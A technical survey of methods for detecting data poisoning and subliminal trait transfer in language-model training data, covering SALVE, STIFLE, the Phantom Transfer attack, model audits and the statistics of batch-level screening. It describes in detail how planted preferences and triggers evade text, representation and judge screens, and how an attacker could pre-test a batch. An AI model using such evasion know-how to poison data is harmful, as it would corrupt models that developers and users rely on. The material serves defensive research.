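The researchers tested STIFLE on ten tasks and nine favourite animals, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the model trained on that task. In every task, some amount of subtraction removed the preference, without harming performance in the nine tasks where they measured it. The direction worked even though it was estimated without the task's own data, so the other nine datasets shared something with that task's dataset.

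A curator can't tell what the trait is from a direction in weight space alone. To identify it, Egan and colleagues subtracted increasing amounts of the direction from the weights and watched the model's answers. Subtracting up to the full amount suppressed the preference. At roughly five to eight times that amount, the model mentioned the animal even in response to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and beyond that it became incoherent. Subtracting so much should have reversed the preference, but the model mentioned the animal when asked for its favourite as well as its least favourite. A curator can therefore use this method to learn what the direction concerns, but not which way the data would push a model.

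### Activations and gradients

Both methods involve some training, though SALVE trains only a soft prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also tested whether a curator could find the trait in an unmodified model as it processes the data. The researchers gave some teachers a system prompt about an animal and used a steering vector for the animal on others. They averaged the original model's activations over 512 examples from a steered teacher and subtracted the average for 512 ordinary number lists. The difference had no visible connection with the animal.

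The researchers got better results from gradients, which they used to calculate how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the numbers more accurately. For Gemma, the average gradient for each dataset pointed partly along the vector used to steer that dataset's teacher. The match was weaker for Llama. For both models, gradients on data from prompted teachers were not useful, which is a serious gap because a system prompt is the easiest way to give a teacher a trait.

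Even the successful result depended on having the right vectors for comparison. When the researchers translated the gradients into the tokens those gradients favoured most, no animal words appeared. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes that the team would probably not have identified the signal without the vectors.

The failure on prompted teachers is hard to reconcile with the finding by Blank and colleagues that a single steering vector largely explains subliminal learning. In the August study, learning such a vector directly from each dataset worked on data from steered teachers but failed on data from prompted ones, even though ordinary fine-tuning on that data did pass on the trait. The two teams used different models and methods, and nobody has settled the disagreement, so a curator can't yet assume that a screen that works on data from one kind of teacher will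 work on data from the other.

Activations may be more useful when the batch contains ordinary text. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added the average to the model's activations while it answered questions, before any fine-tuning, and checked whether its answers changed. For data with a hidden bias towards pandas, the method predicted that fine-tuning would raise the share of Qwen3-14B's answers naming pandas from 13.4% to 25.8%, and the share rose to 30%. For Ronald Reagan, it predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22%, but the rate rose to 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell from 75.8% to 3.4%.

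The prediction took 449 seconds on the panda data, while fine-tuning took 2,519. But Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activations and chose the best result, and a curator wouldn't know which strength to trust. The curator would also have to ask about the right topic, since a panda bias shows up only in answers about animals.

### Small shares of poison

Nobody has tested SALVE or STIFLE on a realistic chat dataset with a small share of poison. The nearest experiment replaced part of SALVE's animal data with random numbers, or with numbers from a teacher that had no trait. As the share of animal data rose, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the point where students began to acquire the preference. This suggests that SALVE mainly misses batches that are too weak to affect students much. However, the clean data also consisted of number lists, which are much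 less varied than a batch of recipes, code and tax questions.

Variety in a batch could be a problem because the hidden instruction might barely change the batch's loss. In the main test, the instruction lowered the average loss by 0.106 compared with Qwen's default prompt. If only 1% of a batch came from that teacher, the same instruction would lower the batch's loss by about 0.001, even if it didn't raise the loss on the other 99%. An ordinary instruction to keep answers short could easily lower it more. The 256 examples that SALVE uses for scoring would include only two or three from the teacher. The researchers suggest dividing a batch into parts and recovering a prompt for each, which could help if the poisoned examples ended up in the same part.

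A related problem arises when no instruction produced the data. On number sequences from steered teachers, SALVE produced a text naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search tested such a text but selected one with a lower loss. A planted pattern that depends on a trigger can be even harder to put into one sentence, and the animal tests included no triggers.

SALVE did work against one attack that makes the text unreadable. The attacker teaches a model a cipher using harmless examples, then fine-tunes it on harmful answers in that cipher. For every combination of four ciphers and two models, at least one of four SALVE runs on 317 such answers returned a prompt about harmful activity. The method worked only with a model that had already learned the cipher, and every example in the batch was harmful.

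STIFLE has a different weakness. Its first assumption fails if a supplier poisons one dataset in ten, because the other nine lack the trait. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait passed on so unevenly is less of a threat. That may be true of a trait that arises by accident, but a developer who trains on the one poisoned dataset still gets the planted behaviour. Egan and colleagues also leave backdoors to future work.

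### False alarms and informed attackers

None of these experiments gives a usable false positive rate. SALVE's 15 control runs on preference data all used the same random sample, so they represent only one clean batch. SALVE also measured only whether the prompts suggested sycophancy or misalignment, and a curator who doesn't know what to look for might react to other content in them. Two of the control prompts identified the model as DeepSeek R1. That detail could reflect where some of the text came from, or it could have been fabricated when a model put the soft prompt into words.

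SALVE can also correctly name a trait that the data wouldn't pass on in ordinary training. It recovered the preferred animals from number sequences written by Llama models, although Llama students trained on those sequences in the usual way barely changed. The warning still has value, because the same data did pass on the preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing.

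STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. If the teacher tends to write short sentences or use a particular layout, that habit will also appear in every dataset and may be the most consistent thing they share. Egan and colleagues recommend exaggerating the direction and removing it only if the model's behaviour changes in a worrying way. They don't report how often this would mislead someone on data from an ordinary teacher. Wang and colleagues included normal data, and their method predicted no bias for any of four targets. However, they treated changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied with the model and task.

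No one has tested these methods against an attacker who tries to evade them, either. The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, whose automated search rewarded datasets for changing a model's behaviour while looking natural and hiding the effect from a judge model. 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours passed a further check by stronger judges not used in the search. Many also affected models other than the small one the search used. The judges in this study read the text, so the result doesn't show that SALVE or STIFLE would also fail. But SALVE takes little compute to run, and an attacker with a copy of the curator's model could use it to check a batch before sending it.

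## A direct test of screening against a diffuse signal

Researchers usually test a new screen on poison they chose themselves, so results for different screens are hard to compare. The fullest comparison on ordinary instruction data comes from Draganov and colleagues, who published an attack called Phantom Transfer in February 2026 and revised the paper in October. They applied ten methods to the same poisoned datasets and trained models on the resulting data, but no method reliably stopped the attack.

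### Short answers with a hidden preference

As in subliminal learning, the attack starts with a teacher model that has a hidden preference, but this teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number lists. The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher kept its answers very short, and the researchers removed any that visibly referred to the target. The remaining answers look ordinary, such as one in a pro-Reagan dataset that lists the three primary colours as red, blue and yellow, or one in a pro-Catholic dataset that gives Madrid as the capital of Spain.

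The researchers fine-tuned four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2) and asked each about 50 questions, such as which religion or president it liked best. The attack success rate, meaning how often the answers named the target, averaged 51% across the four students and four targets for data from a Gemma-3 teacher and 37% for data from a GPT-4.1 teacher. After training on clean short answers, the students almost never named the targets.

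The method isn't limited to favourite things. After training on 5,000 examples from a teacher with a different hidden slant, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of tests, compared with 16% after clean training.

### What the text screens flagged

Draganov and colleagues tested two screens, one based on word frequencies and one using a judge model, each in a basic and an informed version. The informed frequency screen compared the poisoned data with a clean copy, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The table gives the range across the four targets.

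| Screen | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean short answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 4.3–5.4% | Not reported |
| Judge model, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge model, informed | 1.4–5.8% | Not reported |

Every text screen found less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic frequency screen did little better than random selection, and the basic judge did worse than random, flagging clean answers more often than poisoned ones. Both basic screens had found every poisoned example in a dataset that used a conventional trigger, an invented word.

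The frequency screens mostly picked up irrelevant features such as code formatting. The basic judge flagged requests for random passwords and a made-up headline about an actor's death. The informed judge found some traces of the targets. In the pro-UK data, it flagged an answer that gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, and a straight-line equation written in the British style. In the pro-Catholic data, it flagged an answer that gave Latin as the language of the first printing press.

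Such answers suggest that some of the preference was still visible, but removing them didn't stop the attack. Expressing a preference openly also wasn't enough to make an attack strong. When the researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher openly praise the target and left the data unfiltered, students usually named the target or something close to it in fewer than 20% of answers.

### What the models learned after screening

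One of the eleven defences the paper counts is a control that removes a random tenth of the examples. The next table shows the attack success rate after the control, the four text screens, and a treatment in which another model paraphrased every answer. Each cell gives the rate for GPT-4.1 first and GPT-4.1 Mini second, both trained on data from the Gemma-3 teacher.

| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
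|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 64%; 66% | 80%; 78% | 33%; 59% | 50%; 36% |
| Word frequencies, basic | 74%; 72% | 86%; 84% | 10%; 59% | 54%; 36% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 80%; 68% | 88%; 84% | 20%; 57% | 52%; 34% |
| Judge model, basic | 74%; 74% | 74%; 62% | 31%; 47% | 58%; 34% |
| Judge model, informed | 66%; 46% | 64%; 68% | 22%; 55% | 56%; 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 44%; 32% | 60%; 24% | 8%; 22% | 44%; 52% |

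Paraphrasing helped most. It lowered the average attack success rate across all four students to 36%, compared with 48% for the informed judge and 56% for random removal. But its effect was inconsistent. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, while the rate for the UK rose from 36% to 52%.

The averages are better evidence than single cells, which are unreliable because each comes from one training run and about 50 questions. OLMo-2, for instance, named Stalin in 2% of answers after training on the full poisoned dataset, but in 35% after training with a random tenth of it removed. Removing data at random is unlikely to have caused such a rise, so individual runs can differ widely.

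These rates also leave out near misses. After the informed judge had screened the pro-Catholic data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 66% of the time and some form of Christianity, Catholicism included, 92% of the time. The November 2025 post *subliminal learning across models*, an early account of the attack, describes students that came to prefer Lenin when the target was Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy when it was Catholicism. The post suggests that stricter filtering may make the attack less precise rather than weaker.

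Draganov and colleagues tested the remaining five methods on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four were screens based on representations, and the fifth was a classifier trained on real poison. For the four screens, they reported only the attack success rate, so their paper doesn't show what share of the poison each one found.

| Target | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
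|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier had an unrealistic advantage because it learned from labelled examples of all four attacks. It sorted each example into one of five classes, clean or one of the four targets, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, and Stalin was also the class it recognised best. It made no difference to the UK attack, although screening left only 4,266 examples in the UK data, fewer than half the 9,346 left in the Stalin data. So the number of examples left doesn't explain why the Stalin attack failed and the UK attack worked.

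### Why the share of poison matters

The biased teacher wrote every answer in the main datasets, so they were wholly poisoned. This made the test very hard for any method that only removes examples. Suppose a screen catches half of all poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a batch of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned, it would leave 2,000 poisoned examples and 5,700 clean ones, lowering the share of poison from 40% to 26%. In a wholly poisoned batch of the same size, it would leave 5,000 examples, all poisoned.

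Representation screens usually look for a small group of examples that differs from the rest, but a wholly poisoned batch has no clean majority for the poisoned examples to differ from. The screens' failure on such a batch is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on mixed batches. The text screens' detection rates are more informative, because a frequency screen with a clean reference, or a judge given the target, could in principle have flagged most of a wholly poisoned batch.

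The share of poisoned examples appears to determine how strong the attack is. In a post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers report that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The comparison covers only a doubling in size, but the result differs from findings on rare triggers, where a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples is enough however much clean data surrounds them. A reader's comment on the post plausibly suggests that the difference arises because clean answers pull a model back from a general preference, but not from a trigger they never contain.

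Mixing in clean data can therefore be a defence, but Draganov and colleagues point out that it requires a lot of data the curator can trust. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, had a much stronger effect than poisoned answers to sums or factual questions. According to the post, a dataset that was half open-ended poison and half clean answers "doesn't do anything". The revised paper reports only that this mixture was significantly less effective than one in which poisoned answers to narrow questions replaced the clean half.

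Dilution could help an attacker who ties a diffuse signal to a trigger. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

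### How far the result extends

The strength of the attack varied greatly between targets. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, attacks targeting Stalin had success rates of 2% or less in all four students. Draganov and colleagues also made datasets for 30 public figures and trained Gemma-3 models of three sizes on each. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the success rate rose by at least ten percentage points for 11 of the 30 figures. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong but didn't rise for George Orwell or Pablo Picasso. In each of the two smaller models, it rose by at least ten points for only six figures. However, the questions asked for a single favourite, so a model's preference for Orwell could have increased without the model ever naming him.

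The training method also affects the result. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA. When Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model on the released data for three of the targets, LoRA passed on every preference more strongly than full fine-tuning did.

All the datasets taught models to be brief. After training, the students' answers to general questions averaged about 30 to 40 characters, which few developers would want from a chat model. Longer answers would give a teacher more room to express its preference, which might strengthen the attack, but they would also give a reader more chances to notice the preference.

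### Reading the batch as a whole

The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not test whether human reviewers could spot the pattern. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models can often identify by reading the data. Those traces might explain why the attack works across model families, since different models learn many of the same associations between words and subjects.

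A small test in the comments on *subliminal learning across models* suggests that reading many examples together helps a model detect poisoning. A commenter explained the attack to Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, with the most obvious examples removed. The model identified New York City, Stalin and the UK as targets but missed Catholicism and Reagan. One of the post's authors had tried the New York, Stalin and UK datasets without explaining the attack, telling Claude only that the data might be poisoned. Claude recognised only the Stalin data. Its answers for the other two were that the New York data encouraged made-up facts and the UK data weakened the model's design skills.

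Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, do the same thing with arithmetic. Their batch-level screen needs no trial training run:

1. Convert each answer into a vector with a sentence encoder.
2. Have one or more clean models answer the same prompt, and subtract the average of their vectors.
3. Average the differences over the whole batch.
4. From a list of 780 terms, such as countries, companies and religions, find the 20 closest to that average.

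When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the best version of the method found a term related to the target in 97% of datasets. It found terms related to any given wrong target 7% of the time. A curator usually won't know which model wrote the data. When Jürß and Liò used clean answers from other models, the rates were 57% and 11%. The list also made the task easier, because it included all the targets. When they replaced it with 50,000 common words and the teacher was unknown, the method found a related word in only 14% of datasets.

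These results are much better than those of the per-example screens, but every dataset was entirely poisoned and had a single target. The rates for wrong targets therefore don't measure how often the method would flag a clean batch. The method often finds a general subject, such as religion, rather than the exact target, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism.

### Auditing the trained models

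A developer who misses the poison in the data may still notice a change in the trained model's scores on an ordinary benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean short answers from Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after training on poisoned ones. When the answers came from GPT-4.1 instead, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70% for clean data and 56% to 63% for poisoned data. The developer would need comparable clean data to notice such a drop, which might prompt an investigation but wouldn't identify the cause.

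Draganov and colleagues also audited models that had learned to favour Reagan. They used Petri, a tool in which one model converses with another to look for worrying behaviour. Under the default instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention a model's behaviour needs. An unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4, so the tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from it.

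Asking the models directly worked better. The researchers asked each model about its favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should or shouldn't mention, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether something seemed wrong. They repeated the audit on models trained with a conditional version of the attack, using half poisoned and half clean data. These models mentioned Catholicism more often when a prompt referred to Reagan, even after the informed judge had screened the data or another model had paraphrased it.

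| Model | Always favours Reagan: judged suspicious | Favours Catholicism when Reagan comes up: judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

The 30% false alarm rate would limit the questions' usefulness in practice. If 10 of every 100 models were poisoned, the audit would flag all 10, but also 27 of the 90 clean ones. The only control was a Gemma-3 model, so it is unclear how often the audit would flag clean versions of the other three models. Even when the judge correctly flagged a poisoned model, its explanation often missed the cause. The explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1 and 30% of those of Gemma-3, but in none of the audits of the other two poisoned models.

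For the conditional attack, the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, and the judge never identified a backdoor through direct questioning. None of the questions mentioned Reagan, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

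## What statistical screening cannot do

Every example in the main Phantom Transfer datasets was poisoned. When only a tiny share of the data is poisoned, even a very accurate screen flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones.

### Rare poison

Suppose a share π of the examples carries poison, and a screen has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f. The share of flagged examples that really are poisoned is

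πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that corpus would contain about 260 million documents. A screen that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. Fewer than one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned, and reviewing them all at one minute each would take about two years of full-time work. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

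The curator could skip the review and discard everything the screen flagged. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, when even 100 were too few for the attack to work. Rarity therefore makes it hard to find out whether anyone attacked the corpus, but it doesn't prevent a good screen from removing the poison. But curators can't easily tell whether a screen is good, because they can measure its true positive rate only on known attacks. An attacker who expected the screen to catch 99% of poisoned documents could also try to place 25,000, so that 250 would survive.

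Smaller batches are easier to review. In a batch of 1,010 conversations with 10 poisoned ones, a screen with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 9 poisoned conversations and 50 clean ones. Only about 15% of the flags would be correct, but someone could read all 59 conversations in an afternoon, which helps only if they can recognise the poison.

The number of flags doesn't reveal much by itself. The same screen would flag 50 or 51 conversations in a clean batch of this size, give or take 7, so 59 would be unremarkable. With ten times as many clean and poisoned conversations, it would flag about 590, compared with 505 in a clean batch, give or take 22, and that difference would be hard to attribute to chance. But if the batch grew and still contained only 10 poisoned conversations, the excess would stay the same while the random variation increased.

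In the corpus of 260 million documents, the poison would add about 247 flags, but the number of false alarms varies by about 510 by chance alone. The curator would also need to know the false positive rate very precisely. A rate of 0.1001% instead of 0.1% would add 260 false alarms, more than the number of flags the poison adds.

### Pooling weak evidence

A batch-level test is most useful against a diffuse signal. Suppose a curator measures each example along one direction, for instance by projecting its representation onto a vector, and scales the results so that clean examples average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If poisoned examples average 0.02, a threshold that flags 5% of clean examples would flag 5.2% of poisoned ones, so judging examples individually is almost useless.

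The average of n independent examples varies much less than a single example does. Its standard error, the typical size of its random variation, is 1/√n. If each example has an average shift of δ, the batch's score in standard errors is

z = δ√n

Draganov and colleagues used an instruction set of 52,000 examples. At that size, √n is about 228 and the score is 4.6. A clean batch would score at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5 times in a million.

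This calculation assumes that the curator knows which direction to measure. If not, the curator can measure how far the batch's average x̄ lies from the clean average in any direction. With d independent directions, each on the same scale, and the clean average at zero, the test statistic is

T = n‖x̄‖²

For a clean batch, each direction contributes the square of a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. T therefore averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A shift of δ adds nδ² whichever way it points, so the score becomes

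nδ² / √(2d)

For a model whose representations have 4,096 dimensions, nδ² is 20.8 and √(2d) is 90.5, which gives a score of about 0.2. The shift is as large as before, but the other 4,095 directions add noise. If the shift is equally likely to point in any direction, no other test does much better. The curator would need about a million examples to reach a score of 4.6.

Testing a list of candidate directions recovers most of the loss if the list includes the right one. If a curator tests 780 directions, the chance that a clean batch reaches 4.6 on at least one of them is at most 0.4%. With 4,096 directions, the chance is about 2%. This may partly explain why Jürß and Liò's method worked much better with a list of 780 likely targets than with 50,000 common words.

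Clean examples in the batch weaken the test. If only 1% of the batch is poisoned, the average shift falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the score along a known direction falls to 0.05. The score grows with the square root of the number of examples, so the curator would need 10,000 times as many examples, or about 520 million, to bring it back to 4.6. If the direction is unknown, the score depends on the square of the shift, so it falls by a factor of 10,000.

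The curator also needs the clean average, which normally comes from a clean reference. If the reference has m examples, the standard error becomes √(1/n + 1/m). The table shows how these conditions affect the score for a batch of 52,000 examples.

| Share poisoned | Direction | Clean average | Score in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Known | Known exactly | 4.6 |
| 100% | Known | Estimated from 52,000 examples | 3.2 |
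| 100% | Known | Estimated from 1,000 examples | 0.6 |
| 100% | Unknown, 4,096 dimensions | Known exactly | 0.2 |
| 1% | Known | Known exactly | 0.05 |
| 1% | Unknown, 4,096 dimensions | Known exactly | 0.00002 |

With only 1,000 reference examples, enlarging the batch hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from the reference. Without a reference, the curator can only compare examples within the batch. If every example has the same shift, subtracting the batch average removes it. If half the examples have it, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1.0001, while chance alone changes the estimate by about 0.006.

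A poorly matched reference causes the opposite problem. Suppose a clean batch contains slightly more recipes than the reference, and this moves its average by 0.05. It would score 11, and a larger batch would score higher. Pooling averages out random variation but not systematic differences, so a high score shows that the batch differs from the reference without showing that anyone poisoned it.

### Detection without removal

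Even when a pooled test correctly identifies a poisoned batch, it may not reveal which examples to remove. Draganov and colleagues trained a five-class classifier on their own poison and give two accuracy figures for it. Even the lower figure, about 30% against 20% for guessing, could be enough to detect a pattern across many examples, but a classifier with that accuracy would still mislabel about 70% of them.

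Suppose a classifier assigns 30% of pro-UK examples and 20% of clean examples to the UK class. In a half-poisoned batch of 10,000, it would assign about 2,500 examples to that class. In a clean batch of the same size, it would assign about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 40. The excess of 500 would be more than 12 standard deviations, so the curator could be almost certain that something was wrong with the batch.

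Discarding those 2,500 examples would remove 1,500 poisoned ones and 1,000 clean ones, lowering the poisoned share of the batch only from 50% to about 47%. Each classification is weak evidence, because an example assigned to the UK class has a 60% chance of being poisoned, compared with about 47% for any other example. Combining thousands of classifications can provide strong evidence about the whole batch, but it can't establish which individual examples are poisoned.

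A statistical test may show that a mixture of several suppliers' data is poisoned without showing whose data to remove. The choice is easier for a curator who can still refuse the whole batch, because they don't need to work out which parts of it are poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Davies and others that harmless-looking variation in a model's outputs can carry information that checks on individual outputs miss.

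### What the planter can test

Someone who planted a pattern knows exactly where to look for it, so they can run a much stronger test than a curator can. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a legitimate use of this advantage, which is to help the owner of a dataset prove that a company trained a model on it. The owner chooses a random, secret prompt and response, then adds texts to the dataset that teach the model to connect the two, though neither appears in the data.

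After training, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the dataset would include any given secret token about once in 2,457 attempts. If p is that probability and the owner checks n tokens, the chance of at least k hits is

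P(K ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

For 20 tokens, the chance of 17 or more hits is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Bouaziz and colleagues used four secret responses of five tokens each and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and benchmark scores did not change significantly. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the effect.

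A curator who tested the same model without knowing the secret prompts would have almost no chance of finding one. Each prompt was 256 tokens long, which allows more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possibilities, and the model behaved normally when the researchers gave it other random prompts. Without the owner's knowledge, which is like knowing the right direction to test, a curator has to search a space far larger than 4,096 dimensions.

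The poisoned texts were easy to find, however. They read as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter could also remove them. The researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural, so the experiment shows that the planter has an advantage when testing a finished model, but it doesn't show that such poison would get past an ordinary data filter.

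### Poison or an ordinary feature

The pooled test needs a direction and a clean reference, and other screens rely on their own assumptions. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a curator cannot distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

One study's main evidence comes from photographs. Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels correct. A model trained on this data became more likely to label other things as cats when they wore hats. But a photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, and a detector that flagged it might also have to flag photographs with any other unusual accessory.

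An attacker may not need to change the data. Models trained on the unmodified ImageNet learn to associate tennis balls with the tennis ball class so strongly that adding one to another picture can change the model's prediction. Deer antlers have a similar effect in the smaller CIFAR-10 collection. Someone could exploit these natural associations exactly like planted triggers.

Suppose that in 50 conversations a user mentions a small hotel and the assistant recommends it warmly. The hotel's owner may have written these conversations, or the hotel may simply be good. The text could be identical in both cases, so a curator could not determine which explanation is true by any calculation on the text, but might be able to by checking where the conversations came from.

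The photographs are only examples and don't cover every kind of data, but they support a useful way to examine any screen, which is to identify what it assumes. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that the model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Other methods assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a screen makes can try to violate it.

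### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is harder for an attacker to violate without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset among those that appear in the same number of examples. Let g(k) be a model's average score for the given label on examples with a feature, when exactly k other training examples have that feature. Its strength is the gain from adding one more:

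s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful trigger must be strong for some value of k. Without poisoned examples, the model gives the attacker's label a low score, and with all of them it gives a high one, so the score must rise somewhere in between. If another feature of the same size were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the one the attacker chose.

The detector doesn't need to know what the feature is:

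1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. For every pair of examples, estimate how much including the first in the training data changes a model's score on the second.
3. Search for groups of examples that strongly raise one another's scores.
4. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes.
5. Remove the examples that appear most often in the groups found.

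If the assumption about strength holds and the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough, the best group in step 3 contains every example with the trigger and no others. Finding that group can take impractically long, so the researchers used a faster search that isn't guaranteed to find it.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 with eight versions of the attack. The table covers four of them and shows how often a retrained model correctly classified images containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% without screening.

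| Poison | No screening | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% of data | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

In all eight versions, the detector brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because the researchers removed at least 10% of the data each time. An earlier method, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did about as well in most versions.

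The assumption failed at first in the second row of the table. So many images were poisoned that a random half of the data already contained enough to plant the trigger. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. They could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a curator would not have that information.

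The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle for language models. The researchers trained 100,000 small image models for each version of the attack. If a trial fine-tuning run took one hour, 100,000 of them would occupy a processor for more than 11 years. The method is also of little use against a diffuse signal present in every example of a batch, because it relies on comparing training sets with more and fewer examples of a feature.

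### The claim that effective poison is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, where they set out to prove that effectively poisoning a dataset is enough to make the attack detectable.

Their test compares a model trained on trusted data with one trained on the suspect data. For each input, it rules out labels for each model at a chosen error rate ε, and the remaining labels form that model's prediction set. On clean data from the same source, each set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. If the two sets are independent, both contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε at 5%, the sets should therefore have no label in common in less than 10% of cases.

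Suppose an attacker has taught a model to label any fighter jet with a pink square as an airliner. Each number below measures how well a label fits, and a model rules out labels that score 0.05 or less.

| Label | Model trained on trusted data | Model trained on suspect data | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The first model allows only "fighter jet" and the second only "airliner". No label survives in both, so the test flags the image.

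On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the test missed at most 1.4% of images with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It also worked against a subtler attack that makes tiny changes to some images so that the model misclassifies a different one. There it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3%, although the attack succeeded only 35% of the time.

The proof depends heavily on how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The prediction set of the model trained on trusted data must exclude the attacker's label, and the poisoned model's set must exclude every other label, so by definition the two sets have no labels in common. The theory adds a limit on how often this would happen with clean data.

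The two papers also give the curator different information, so they don't contradict each other:

| | Khaddaj and colleagues' argument | Esfandiari and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted clean data | None | A clean version of the dataset |
| Possible outputs | Labels | A finite list of labels |
| Kind of attack | Any trigger, including natural features | A trigger that reliably changes the label |
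| Conclusion | No general way to identify poison | Effective poison is detectable |

A model trained on the original ImageNet has never learned to associate hats with cats, so comparing it with the poisoned model could reveal that change. But the original data already contains the association with tennis balls, so both models would give the same answer and the comparison would reveal nothing.

A curator of conversations would find it hard to meet the theorem's conditions. Chat models can produce an unlimited number of responses, although the curator could group them into a few categories, such as compliance and refusal. The test also needs inputs on which the two models disagree. In the experiments, half the test images contained the trigger, but for a model with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, the curator would have to ask a question that reveals it.

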